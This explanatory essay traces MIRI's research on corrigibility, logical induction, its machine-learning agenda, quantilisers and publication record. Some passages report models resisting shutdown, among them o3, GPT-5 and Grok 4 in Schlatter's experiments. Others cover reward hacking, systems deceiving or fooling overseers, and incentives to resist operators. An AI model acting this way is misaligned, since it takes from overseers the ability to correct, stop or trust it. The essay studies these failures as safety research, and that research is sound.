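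According to Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), no existing algorithm met all the 2015 criteria. They preferred a method called causal indifference, which gives an agent no incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but does give it an incentive to be ready to obey and to avoid building agents that will not. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that can start from any goal and meets all the conditions except the one about successors, for which the paper offers an extension. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from the off-switch game and Thornley and treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences.

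### Principles and tests for language models

AI developers have mostly taken up the informal idea of corrigibility, and rely on training instead of a specially designed utility function. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. Anthropic wants this to take priority over Claude's other values because training may have got those values wrong. Carey likewise wanted a shutdown module to work even if the agent's other values were wrong, but also wanted the module to be verified separately from the rest of the system, which nobody can do with a trained disposition.

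Experiments give some idea of how current models behave. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

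Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply, which suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of it. Carrying on would not have caused serious harm in any of Schlatter's tests, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do when shutdown mattered.

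## How does logical induction put odds on unproved mathematics?

An agent that calculates expected utility needs a probability for everything that could affect the outcome. For the agents MIRI studied, this often included mathematical facts that nobody had worked out, such as what a successor's program will do or whether an opponent's program will cooperate. MIRI used the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out.

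Mathematicians are often uncertain about statements that no one has proved or disproved. In 2014, Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, which seemed to support the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs differ by two. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wrote that the proof tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture, and asked how much it should rise, a question that probability theory does not answer.

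### Why ordinary probability fails

Suppose someone knows a computer's program but not what it will print. If the output depends on a coin toss they did not see, they have to look at the coin. But if the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, they could find out just by thinking for long enough.

Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so any true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must be equally sure of that.

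Logicians call probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. If a computation finishes, the statement of its output is a theorem, so a coherent reasoner would already have to know the output of every such computation, which no program can do. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, recognised this problem in 1950.

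The usual defence of the probability rules has the same flaw. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit of pi can also take money from anyone who has not, so avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all of mathematics.

In 2012 Abram Demski described a program whose probabilities become coherent if it runs forever. Eventual coherence is too weak a requirement. A program could give every statement probability 0, search for proofs, and change the probability to 1 whenever it found one. It would be right eventually, but MIRI wanted probabilities that were sensible before a proof was found.

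### Two partial results

MIRI's researchers released two papers on this in April 2016. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with logical relations between statements. They considered sequences of statements that a program can write out in polynomial time, which means that the time needed for the nth statement grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The statements may be easy to write and still very hard to prove. A method that revises its probabilities step by step is inductively coherent if:

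1. the probability of a contradiction approaches 0;
2. whenever each statement in such a sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth statement at step n settles towards some value;
3. whenever three such sequences provably have exactly one true statement in each nth place, the probabilities of those three statements at step n approach a total of 1.

Each theorem in a sequence can be grouped with two contradictions, so that exactly one statement in each triple is true. Since the probability of a contradiction approaches 0, the third condition requires the probability of the nth theorem at step n to approach 1, even if the proofs get longer so quickly that the method has not found them yet.

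Their algorithm picks programs at random, favouring short ones, and treats each program's output as a list of claims. If the claims are consistent with arithmetic and with those already accepted, the algorithm accepts them. Otherwise it discards them. The probability of a statement is the chance that this process accepts it. At step n, the algorithm looks for contradictions only among proofs of up to 2^n symbols, so it always finishes.

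But this method may not recognise statistical patterns. If nobody can compute the 10^100th digit of pi, a sensible person would give it a 10% chance of being a 7, but the three conditions don't require this.

An earlier paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), concentrated on such patterns. The paper, which Evan Lloyd later presented for MIRI's Los Angeles group, proposes a test based on Benford's law, the observation that in many collections about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1. The test uses a sequence that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987 and continues with a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. Nobody can compute the first digit of such a number, but a good method should learn to put the chance that it is a 1 at about 30%, and the paper describes an algorithm that does.

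The second paper of April 2016, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), examined why such learning is difficult. It considered a learner that sees the results of small computations and predicts those of larger ones. The learner has to wait longer and longer to find out whether each prediction was right, and this can make bad forecasters look good.

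Their example uses fair coins. A forecaster must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and sees each result only after making all the predictions for that coin. The penalty is the square of the error. An honest forecaster always answers 50% and loses 0.25 per prediction. A gambler always answers "heads" with certainty, and loses nothing per prediction on heads and 1 on tails. If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, the honest forecaster has lost about 278 after 1,111 predictions and the gambler only 111. If the fifth lands tails, the gambler's loss rises to 10,111 and the honest forecaster's to about 2,778. The lead keeps changing for ever, so comparing total losses never settles which forecaster is better.

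They solved this with an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters only on predictions far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. This leaves at most one prediction per coin, and the gambler now loses 0.5 on average, twice as much as the honest forecaster. If one of the forecasters EvOp draws on gives the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there become equally good in the long run. The bounds on how long this takes are very weak. The main result also assumes that the outcomes are random, so that correct probabilities exist, whereas a digit of pi is fixed.

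*Inductive Coherence* ends by saying that it was not yet clear how to reconcile its approach with the Benford paper's. The two kinds of method check different things. The random-program method rejects contradictions but does not count how often similar statements have turned out true. EvOp scores predictions against results, but its guarantee does not require the probabilities of related statements to be consistent with each other. MIRI needed a single test that a method would fail if it either ignored how often similar statements had been true or gave related statements inconsistent probabilities.

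### A market in statements

Five months later, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed such a test, modeled as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement and must buy or sell at those prices. A slow "deductive process" outputs theorems over time. In their standard example, by day n it has output everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters.

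Each trader is a program. On day n, it has time polynomial in n to produce a strategy, which is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell given the prices so far, including that day's. A trader does not need to determine whether a statement is true. For example, it can compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

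Strategies must be continuous, so a small change in price can cause only a small change in the order. This rule handles versions of the liar paradox such as "my price today is below 50 cents", which traders want to buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above. If they could switch abruptly, no price would balance their orders. A trader who has to change gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

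Valuing a trader's holdings is awkward, because much of what it owns has been neither proved nor refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore valued them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the trader's daily trades, including the cash it pays or receives, they considered all the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

for every day n and every assignment W that fits the theorems published by day n. A trader exploits the market if these values have a floor but no ceiling. This gives the definition on which the whole paper rests:

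**Logical induction criterion:** no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits the market.

A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. A market would fail it if, for example, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were always 50 cents. A trader could then buy one share a day. If the deductive process published the theorem on day 10, the trader would have risked only $5 by then, and every later purchase would make a sure profit of 50 cents.

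A trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but cannot prove or refute either one. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two statements is true in every remaining assignment.

The criterion relaxes the Dutch book argument. A reasoner only has to be safe from bookmakers who can find their bets in polynomial time, not from one who knows all of mathematics.

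### The algorithm

It is not obvious that any program can set prices that satisfy the criterion, because there are infinitely many traders and they all react to the prices. The main result of the paper is an algorithm that can. It has three parts:

1. *Budgets.* For every trader and every whole number of dollars b, the algorithm creates a version of the trader with a budget of b. It scales down this version's orders so that the losses can never exceed b. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses anyway, so with a large enough budget its version makes exactly the same trades.
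2. *A weighted sum.* The algorithm lists all the traders, lets the kth one start on day k, and adds up all the budgeted versions. The version of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2^(k+b). The sum is itself a trader, and it can never lose more than $2, which is the total of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b. If any single trader could exploit the market, the sum could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
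3. *Prices.* On day n, the algorithm reads the combined strategy and searches for prices at which that day's trade gains at most 1/2^n dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The combined trader can therefore gain at most $1 over all time (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). This means it does not exploit the market, and so no trader does.

Garrabrant and colleagues used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist. The theorem guarantees that any continuous rule for moving the points of a cube within the cube leaves at least one point where it is. Each point here is a list of prices between 0 and 1. The rule adds to each price the number of shares that the combined strategy would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the strategies' trades vary continuously with prices.

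At a fixed point, the strategy cannot profit. If it bought shares in a statement priced below $1, the rule would raise the price, so it buys only at $1, the most a share can be worth. Likewise, it sells only at $0. For example, if there is one statement and the strategy buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, the rule moves every price to p + 0.6 − p = 0.6. The fixed point is 60 cents, where the strategy does not trade. The algorithm tries every possible list of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

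### Pricing the digits of pi

Consider a series of statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7," for larger and larger n. Each is easy to write down, but the digit is too far out for anyone to compute in time. Suppose that one in ten of these statements is true and that the market keeps pricing them at 5 cents each.

A cautious trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles it, and then buys another, so it never has more than one unsettled share at risk. A hundred shares cost $5, and about ten of them pay $1 each, for a profit of about $5. The trader may lose money at first, but because the proportion of 7s approaches one in ten, its losses are bounded and its profit eventually grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, which cannot happen if the market is a logical inductor.

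The proof applies this idea to any price that keeps falling below 10 cents by some fixed margin. If the margin is 4 cents, the trader buys as much as its risk limit allows at prices below 6 cents and tapers its orders to nothing at 8 cents. In the long run, its holdings are worth at least one cent for every share it has bought, minus $1, under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. If the price were 15 cents, a trader could sell, taking in $15 per hundred shares and paying out about $10. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. When a proof later settles the digit, that statement's price moves to $1 or $0.

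The argument holds only if the digits look random to the traders, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues assumed, but did not prove, that this is true of pi. If somebody found a quick way to predict the digits, some trader would use it and the prices would change to match.

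The coin problem also arises here in a new form. Suppose one distant digit decides whether the first statement is true, another decides the next ten together, another the next hundred, and so on. The proportion of true statements swings up and down forever. If those digits are as unpredictable as they seem, a stronger version of the theorem still brings each price to 50 cents. Much like EvOp, it uses only selections that spread their statements out over time.

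### What follows from the criterion

Most of the paper's proofs show that if the theorem were false, some trader could exploit the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, gives the general argument. If a pattern in logic can be spotted efficiently and the prices do not reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to make money. A logical inductor must therefore learn the pattern.

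The price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The final prices are coherent in the ordinary sense, so every theorem ends at $1 and every refutable statement at $0. A statement that PA can neither prove nor refute ends strictly in between. If its price sank towards $0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, spending no more than $1 in total to collect an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1.

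**Timely learning.** If a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and PA can prove this for each input by working through the computation but cannot prove it in general. The prices come to reflect the pattern long before the deductive process proves the individual cases. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" also approach a total of $1, even when nobody can tell which is right. Every logical inductor is therefore also inductively coherent.

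"Timely" refers to the number of days, not computing time. The algorithm may take longer to set one day's prices than the program would take to run. The prediction comes before the program's result only if the program is slower than the algorithm.

**Calibration.** Among all the statements priced near 80 cents on the day they come up, the proportion that are true settles near 80%, if it settles at all. Otherwise, it keeps returning to about 80%. This is weak on its own, because a forecaster could achieve it by quoting 80% for some statements it is sure of. A further theorem rules out such tricks by showing that no efficient way of selecting statements reveals a lasting bias in the prices, as long as the proportion of true statements in the selection settles down.

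Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor based on PA becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to any given finite length. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. The price of "PA is consistent", which sets no limit on length, stays below $1 for ever because PA cannot prove it.

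A logical inductor can also put prices on statements about its own prices. Suppose the nth statement is "this statement's price on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the nth statement's price on day n approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 it will fall on. This resembles the probabilistic logic of 2013, except that a program can compute the prices.

**Self-trust.** The price today approaches the price that the reasoner expects at any chosen later date, so it never expects to change its mind in a particular direction. Roughly, for any probability p:

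P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Suppose the reasoner thinks φ unlikely but learns that it will later give φ more than 95%. It should then give φ at least 95% now. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner does not prove that its later beliefs are true. It learns to rely on them with an error that shrinks over time. The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold in place of the sharp ">", because with a sharp threshold it would be false. For example, if φ is "my later price for φ will be below 50 cents", then learning that the price will be 50 cents or more shows that φ is false. In such cases the reasoner correctly does not defer to its later self.

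Paul Christiano had argued that an agent should trust itself as far as experience justifies, but he had no exact account of how it would learn to do so. The self-trust theorem gives such an account for beliefs about mathematics. It does not cover a successor that also chooses actions, the case that made MIRI interested in the Löbian obstacle.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: a program can carry it out, and nobody can exploit it in practice. They proved that ten more follow, and took this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as a single condition about bets leads to all the rules of ordinary probability. That inference is fair, although they conceded that people could disagree about how well the algorithm achieves a property that holds only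 in the long run.

### What it cannot do

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend anyone to use the algorithm. They compared it to Solomonoff induction and proved that its final prices can predict any string of bits as well as Solomonoff's method does, up to a constant factor. Unlike Solomonoff's method, their algorithm can in principle run on a real computer, but it has what they called "abysmal runtime" because it tries every possible trader and searches for prices by brute force.

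There is also no way to calculate how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement, a day after which the price must be above 99 cents if the statement is a theorem, and similar deadlines for prices closer to $1. The price of a statement that is not a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. The program could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. No program can do this, so no such calculation exists for any logical inductor.

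The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. A logical inductor altered to set every price on day 23 to 0 would still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The theorems therefore offer no assurance to a person who needs the probability of one statement by Friday.

The algorithm also lacks a method for choosing actions, including which question to work on next. A user can't direct it to focus on Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, because it works on all statements at once.

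Logical induction also leaves open the problem of logical counterfactuals, on which functional decision theory depends. A logical inductor can estimate how likely A would be if B were true by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. If B is consistent with the axioms, this works well, and the resulting prices form a logical inductor for arithmetic with B added. But if the deductive process refutes B, as it would refute "Fermat's last theorem is false", both prices go to 0, and no theorem guarantees that their ratio is sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that the prices from before the refutation would give reasonable answers, but they could not prove it. An agent that is nearly certain what it will do therefore still has no reliable way to work out what would happen if it did something else.

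### Follow-up work

The 2016 paper suggested choosing a narrow subject and a set of fast traders, finding approximately stable prices with standard machine-learning methods, and seeing whether the result learns to respect logic. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tries something similar with language models. Other researchers had used Dutch books to measure how inconsistent a model's probabilities are, or had proposed penalties for inconsistency. The 2026 paper makes resistance to Dutch books part of the training, using limited classes of traders and an adversary that learns to find profitable bets. The 2016 theorems do not apply to such a model because they require a market that withstands every polynomial-time trader forever, but researchers can at least test whether the model resists a limited set of traders.

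*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey addressed to mathematicians, returns to programs that read each other's source code. FairBot and its variants with limited proof length respond only to whether they find a proof. If the statement being traded is "my opponent cooperates", a logical inductor gives a program a degree of confidence that it can revise while the search for a proof continues. The program would still need a rule for what to do at, say, 70% confidence, and it would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

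## What was the second agenda, on machine learning?

The agent foundations agenda took no position on how people would build advanced AI. By 2016, the rise of deep learning had made it more likely that they would use machine learning. Around March, Jessica Taylor, who had joined MIRI the year before, began to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. Some other researchers had started to expect advanced AI sooner. She discussed this with Yudkowsky, Soares and Paul Christiano, and drew up a list of problems.

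In May, MIRI (2016) announced the new programme in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* and asked what would follow if techniques similar to existing machine learning produced AI with general abilities. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year. In July they and Yudkowsky published the agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which described eight areas of research.

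In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) also hoped the new agenda would encourage more alignment work by outside researchers in machine learning. But *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new approaches that have a firmer theoretical basis. The second agenda was a hedge that, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), would help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing techniques.

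Much of the agenda concerns systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction, such as planning a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Some of its eight areas are about giving such a system the right goal, and others are about limiting the damage if the goal is slightly wrong. Taylor and colleagues kept MIRI's requirement that methods still work on much more capable systems and wanted guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes".

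### Keeping people involved

The first three areas make a system safer by giving it less autonomy.

**Ambiguous training data.** Training data can fit more than one rule, as with the tank detector that had learned the weather. Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a program in his laboratory that seemed to recognise types of bugs on microscope slides. It was going by the size of the bubbles, because the laboratory had made each type's slides on a different day. Soares had wanted systems to notice such ambiguities and ask about them. In one existing method, "knows what it knows" learning, a program keeps every rule that still looks plausible, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, including that one of the rules is correct, it is guaranteed to make no serious mistakes and to ask a limited number of questions. But efficient versions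 existed only for simple kinds of rule.

**Imitating humans.** A designer who cannot write down human values might build a system that does what a trusted person would do after some thought. But the system might learn to imitate the person only superficially. One training method uses a second program that tries to distinguish the system's answers from a person's. If that program can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the system learns to give answers that are grammatical but may be wrong. Imitation could also make difficult tasks harder to learn. To imitate an engineer designing a jet engine, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than the engineering.

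**Informed oversight.** People could also train a system by rating its actions, but some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A program that writes novels might reword an existing one, and a reader more intelligent than the program could still miss the plagiarism. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Christiano suggested that the system produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books it had drawn on. Nobody knew what kind of report would also expose misbehaviour that the designers had not thought of.

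### Limiting what a system does on its own

The other five areas are meant for situations in which people cannot supervise every decision.

**Goals about the world.** Suppose designers train a system to put a sandwich in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. The system could satisfy all three with a printed picture, a rock of the right weight and a trick on the person. Better sensors would only postpone the problem, so Taylor and colleagues sketched a different approach:

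1. Put a real sandwich in the room and record the state of the system's internal model of the world.
2. Reward the system for reaching similar states, comparing them by features that help predict future observations. Moving the camera would expose the printed picture, so the fake state should look different from the real one.
3. Allow only features that change slowly. Otherwise the system could connect itself to a virtual world in which every future observation matches a real sandwich. Just before entering, it could still turn back and find no sandwich, so that moment is far from the goal. If features cannot jump, the next moment is far from it too.

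They had not worked out the mathematics of this or tested it.

**Conservative concepts.** A system that has learned from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might make extremely small screwdrivers because they are cheap. The examples do not rule these out, since nobody thought to include any. But if the system's concept is too strict, it will accept only the screwdrivers it has seen. MIRI used the example of a cooking robot with an understocked fridge to show how this area differs from the first. A robot that detects ambiguity asks whether cats are food, while a conservative robot assumes that they are not.

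**Impact measures** are meant to discourage unwanted side effects, such as a system stripping the neighbours' houses for materials while building a house for a homeless family. One proposal, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, penalises the difference between the world the system expects to produce and the world it expects if it does nothing. But the family living in the new house also counts as a difference, so the system could reduce its penalty by locking them out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal. This is only a rough guide. It would exempt the collapse of a badly built house, which follows from building it, and penalise spending money on materials, which is acceptable but does not follow from the finished house.

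**Mild optimisation.** A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every available resource to make sure that it had made 1,000. Its designers want it to stop trying once it has probably succeeded. Nick Bostrom had suggested having the system accept any plan that is good enough, but the first such plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Taylor and colleagues proposed testing mild optimisation methods on video games with deliberate bugs, to see which methods score well without exploiting the bugs.

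**Averting instrumental incentives.** MIRI's work on the shutdown button addressed only some of the reasons an agent has to gather resources and resist or deceive its operators. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would also remove incentives nobody had foreseen. They considered a system that knows it is flawed and therefore lets people stop it. A simple version would list the ways it might be flawed and plan around them, but this fails if the list is also flawed.

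### Quantilisers

The most precise proposal for mild optimisation came from a paper Taylor had written in 2015. A quantiliser needs a probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution, which might reflect how often people take each action. It then chooses as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
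3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

Suppose a system's goal is to make money on the stock market, and people would be equally likely to use any of 10,000 plans. The most profitable plan would crash the market, but the system's utility function ignores crashes. An agent that maximises expected utility always chooses that plan, while a person chooses it once in 10,000 times. A quantiliser with q = 1% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the crash once in 100 times.

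The same limit holds for every kind of harm. If P(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that a causes, which is never below zero. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harm is, so it is useful when something is missing from the utility function.

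Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. To protect against every possible harm, an agent must never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, because all the harm might come from that action. The agent then maximises expected utility by giving the top-ranked action the highest probability this limit allows, then doing the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantiliser.

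The guarantee has little value unless ordinary behaviour is very safe. If people cause a disaster once in 50 attempts, the limit on the chance of disaster for q = 1% is 200%, which rules out nothing. Good actions also have to be fairly common. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million for the quantiliser to find it reliably, and the limit on harm becomes a million times the ordinary level. Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was meeting both conditions, so that a random choice from the best 1% solves the task and a random choice from the whole distribution is still safe.

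The limit also applies to only one decision at a time. Two decisions in a row, each with q = 1%, can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as it would ordinarily be. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

An agent might also hand its work to a more dangerous one. An agent that accepts any good-enough plan might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach its threshold. MIRI thought a quantiliser could avoid this if the base distribution made such delegation rare. Demski and Garrabrant were less confident, because a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers. If human engineers commonly build maximisers, a quantiliser that imitates them may do so too. Demski and Garrabrant also worried that operators could keep lowering q and seeing better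 performance until the system suddenly failed.

A small experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) supports the basic idea. Agents moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and a faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent collected about as much displayed reward and much more true reward, although its results varied more between runs. The quantilising agent's best setting depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer may not know in advance.

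Building a quantiliser out of a modern AI system is harder. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one writer said that how to train one is an open problem. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that departs further from maximising and uses no utility function.

### Comparison with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

A month before MIRI published its agenda, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano and two others released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The two lists have a common background. Christiano and Yudkowsky suggested many of the initial ideas for MIRI's agenda, and Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt discussed it with Taylor before the May announcement. MIRI matched the topics roughly as follows:

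| MIRI's agenda | "Concrete Problems" |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous training data | Robustness when new data differ from the training data |
| Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Goals about the world | Avoiding reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in an unintended way |
| Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects |
| Human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimisation, instrumental incentives | – |
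| – | Safe exploration: trying new actions without doing serious damage |

Even the matching topics differ in emphasis. Scalable oversight is about systems whose work people can check only in part, because human feedback is expensive, while informed oversight is about systems that might deceive someone who checks everything.

"Concrete Problems" focused on long-term problems that researchers could already study by experimenting with existing systems. Taylor and colleagues spent more time on new directions and less on extending existing research. This let them consider dangers that weak systems could not yet pose, but left several of their problems without an obvious first experiment. Their list was closer to mainstream research than agent foundations was, but further from it than "Concrete Problems".

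### Why the work stopped

Soares had predicted modest progress in 2016 on both value specification and error tolerance, the categories that cover most of the agenda. This was a 3 on MIRI's scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). In April 2017 MIRI scored value specification at 2 and error tolerance at 1, based on its own impressions. Both fell short of the prediction, while logical uncertainty and naturalised induction together scored 5. MIRI expected only a 1 for both value specification and error tolerance in 2017. In July, after Taylor and LaVictoire had left, it cut back its work on the agenda.

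Taylor gave her personal explanation in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She thought the main reason was how hard the problems were. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas the researchers working on logical uncertainty had a strong intuition that a solution existed. It was also unclear what would count as a solution. For example, nobody could state the problem of goals about the world as a mathematical question, and Taylor preferred theory to experiments. Her work with Ryan Carey on ambiguous training data looked like a dead end in retrospect.

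But Taylor wrote that, although she was officially in charge of the agenda, she had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction and why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but that it had made the official story "somewhat misleading". The lack of results is weaker evidence that the problems were intractable if, by her account, the agenda never received the year of concentrated work that MIRI had announced. She still recommended the paper to people new to AI safety.

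MIRI had lost interest in the agenda even though the reasons for starting it had become stronger. In the same April post, it gave more weight than before to general AI arriving before 2035 and sharing features with existing machine learning. In December, MIRI moved most of the remaining problems into a new category, "robust delegation", which covers handing tasks to agents one can trust. Its later *2017 in review* called these problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

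### What replaced it

The programming-based research that MIRI began in 2017 grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* describes building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. MIRI expected any general AI built on principles like those of 2018 to be too opaque to align. The second agenda had been about making such a system safe, whereas the new research aimed to find a different kind of system.

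MIRI kept most of the details private, so outsiders had little to judge. It had explained in 2017 that publishing might help others build general AI sooner, and that researchers would save time if they did not have to weigh this risk for each result. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports Soares's conclusion that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in these directions to make them their main focus. Work on agent foundations had continued alongside them.

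Researchers elsewhere are still working on at least two of the eight problems. Thornley's 2025 proposal for agents that do not resist shutdown, and 2026 experiments by Cullen and colleagues, address one of the instrumental incentives on Taylor's list. Other work studies the dangers of optimising a flawed goal too hard. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares several methods for steering a system towards a flawed measure of quality. In its small numerical example, the system's ordinary outputs have an average true value of 0.31. When the measure overrated rare, bad outputs, the most flexible method raised this average to 0.67, but it fell to 0.40 as the method optimised harder, while a more restricted method ended at 0.60. When the measure's error lay close to the system's ordinary behaviour, the restricted method fell to 0.04. Quantilisers have the same weakness,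 because they also stay close to ordinary behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is safe.

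## Where was the work published, and how did peer review treat it?

MIRI's list of publications has 41 technical entries for 2014 to 2017. By the end of 2017, nine had appeared at conferences, eight at workshops and one in a book. Of the other 23, ten were preprints and 13 were reports or notes that MIRI issued itself. None of the 41 had yet appeared in a journal.

This count excludes work on forecasting, history and ethics, introductions to AI risk, and the first agenda's annotated bibliography. Like MIRI, it lists some versions of the same work separately, so logical induction has three entries and the original work on programs that cooperate by proof has two.

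### What a workshop paper is worth

In most sciences a conference talk counts for less than a journal article, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Several experts review each full paper before the meeting, and the leading conferences reject most submissions.

A workshop is a smaller meeting on one topic, usually held alongside a large conference. Referees read these papers too, but they expect early ideas and accept a larger share. A workshop paper brings comments and an audience but does little for an academic career, and researchers often submit a fuller version elsewhere later. Six of MIRI's eight workshop papers were at AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, which can mislead outsiders because none was part of the main programme. "Corrigibility", for instance, went to the AI and Ethics workshop there, as MIRI announced in October 2014. The paper proved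 useful despite its modest venue, and researchers were still testing designs against its conditions a decade later.

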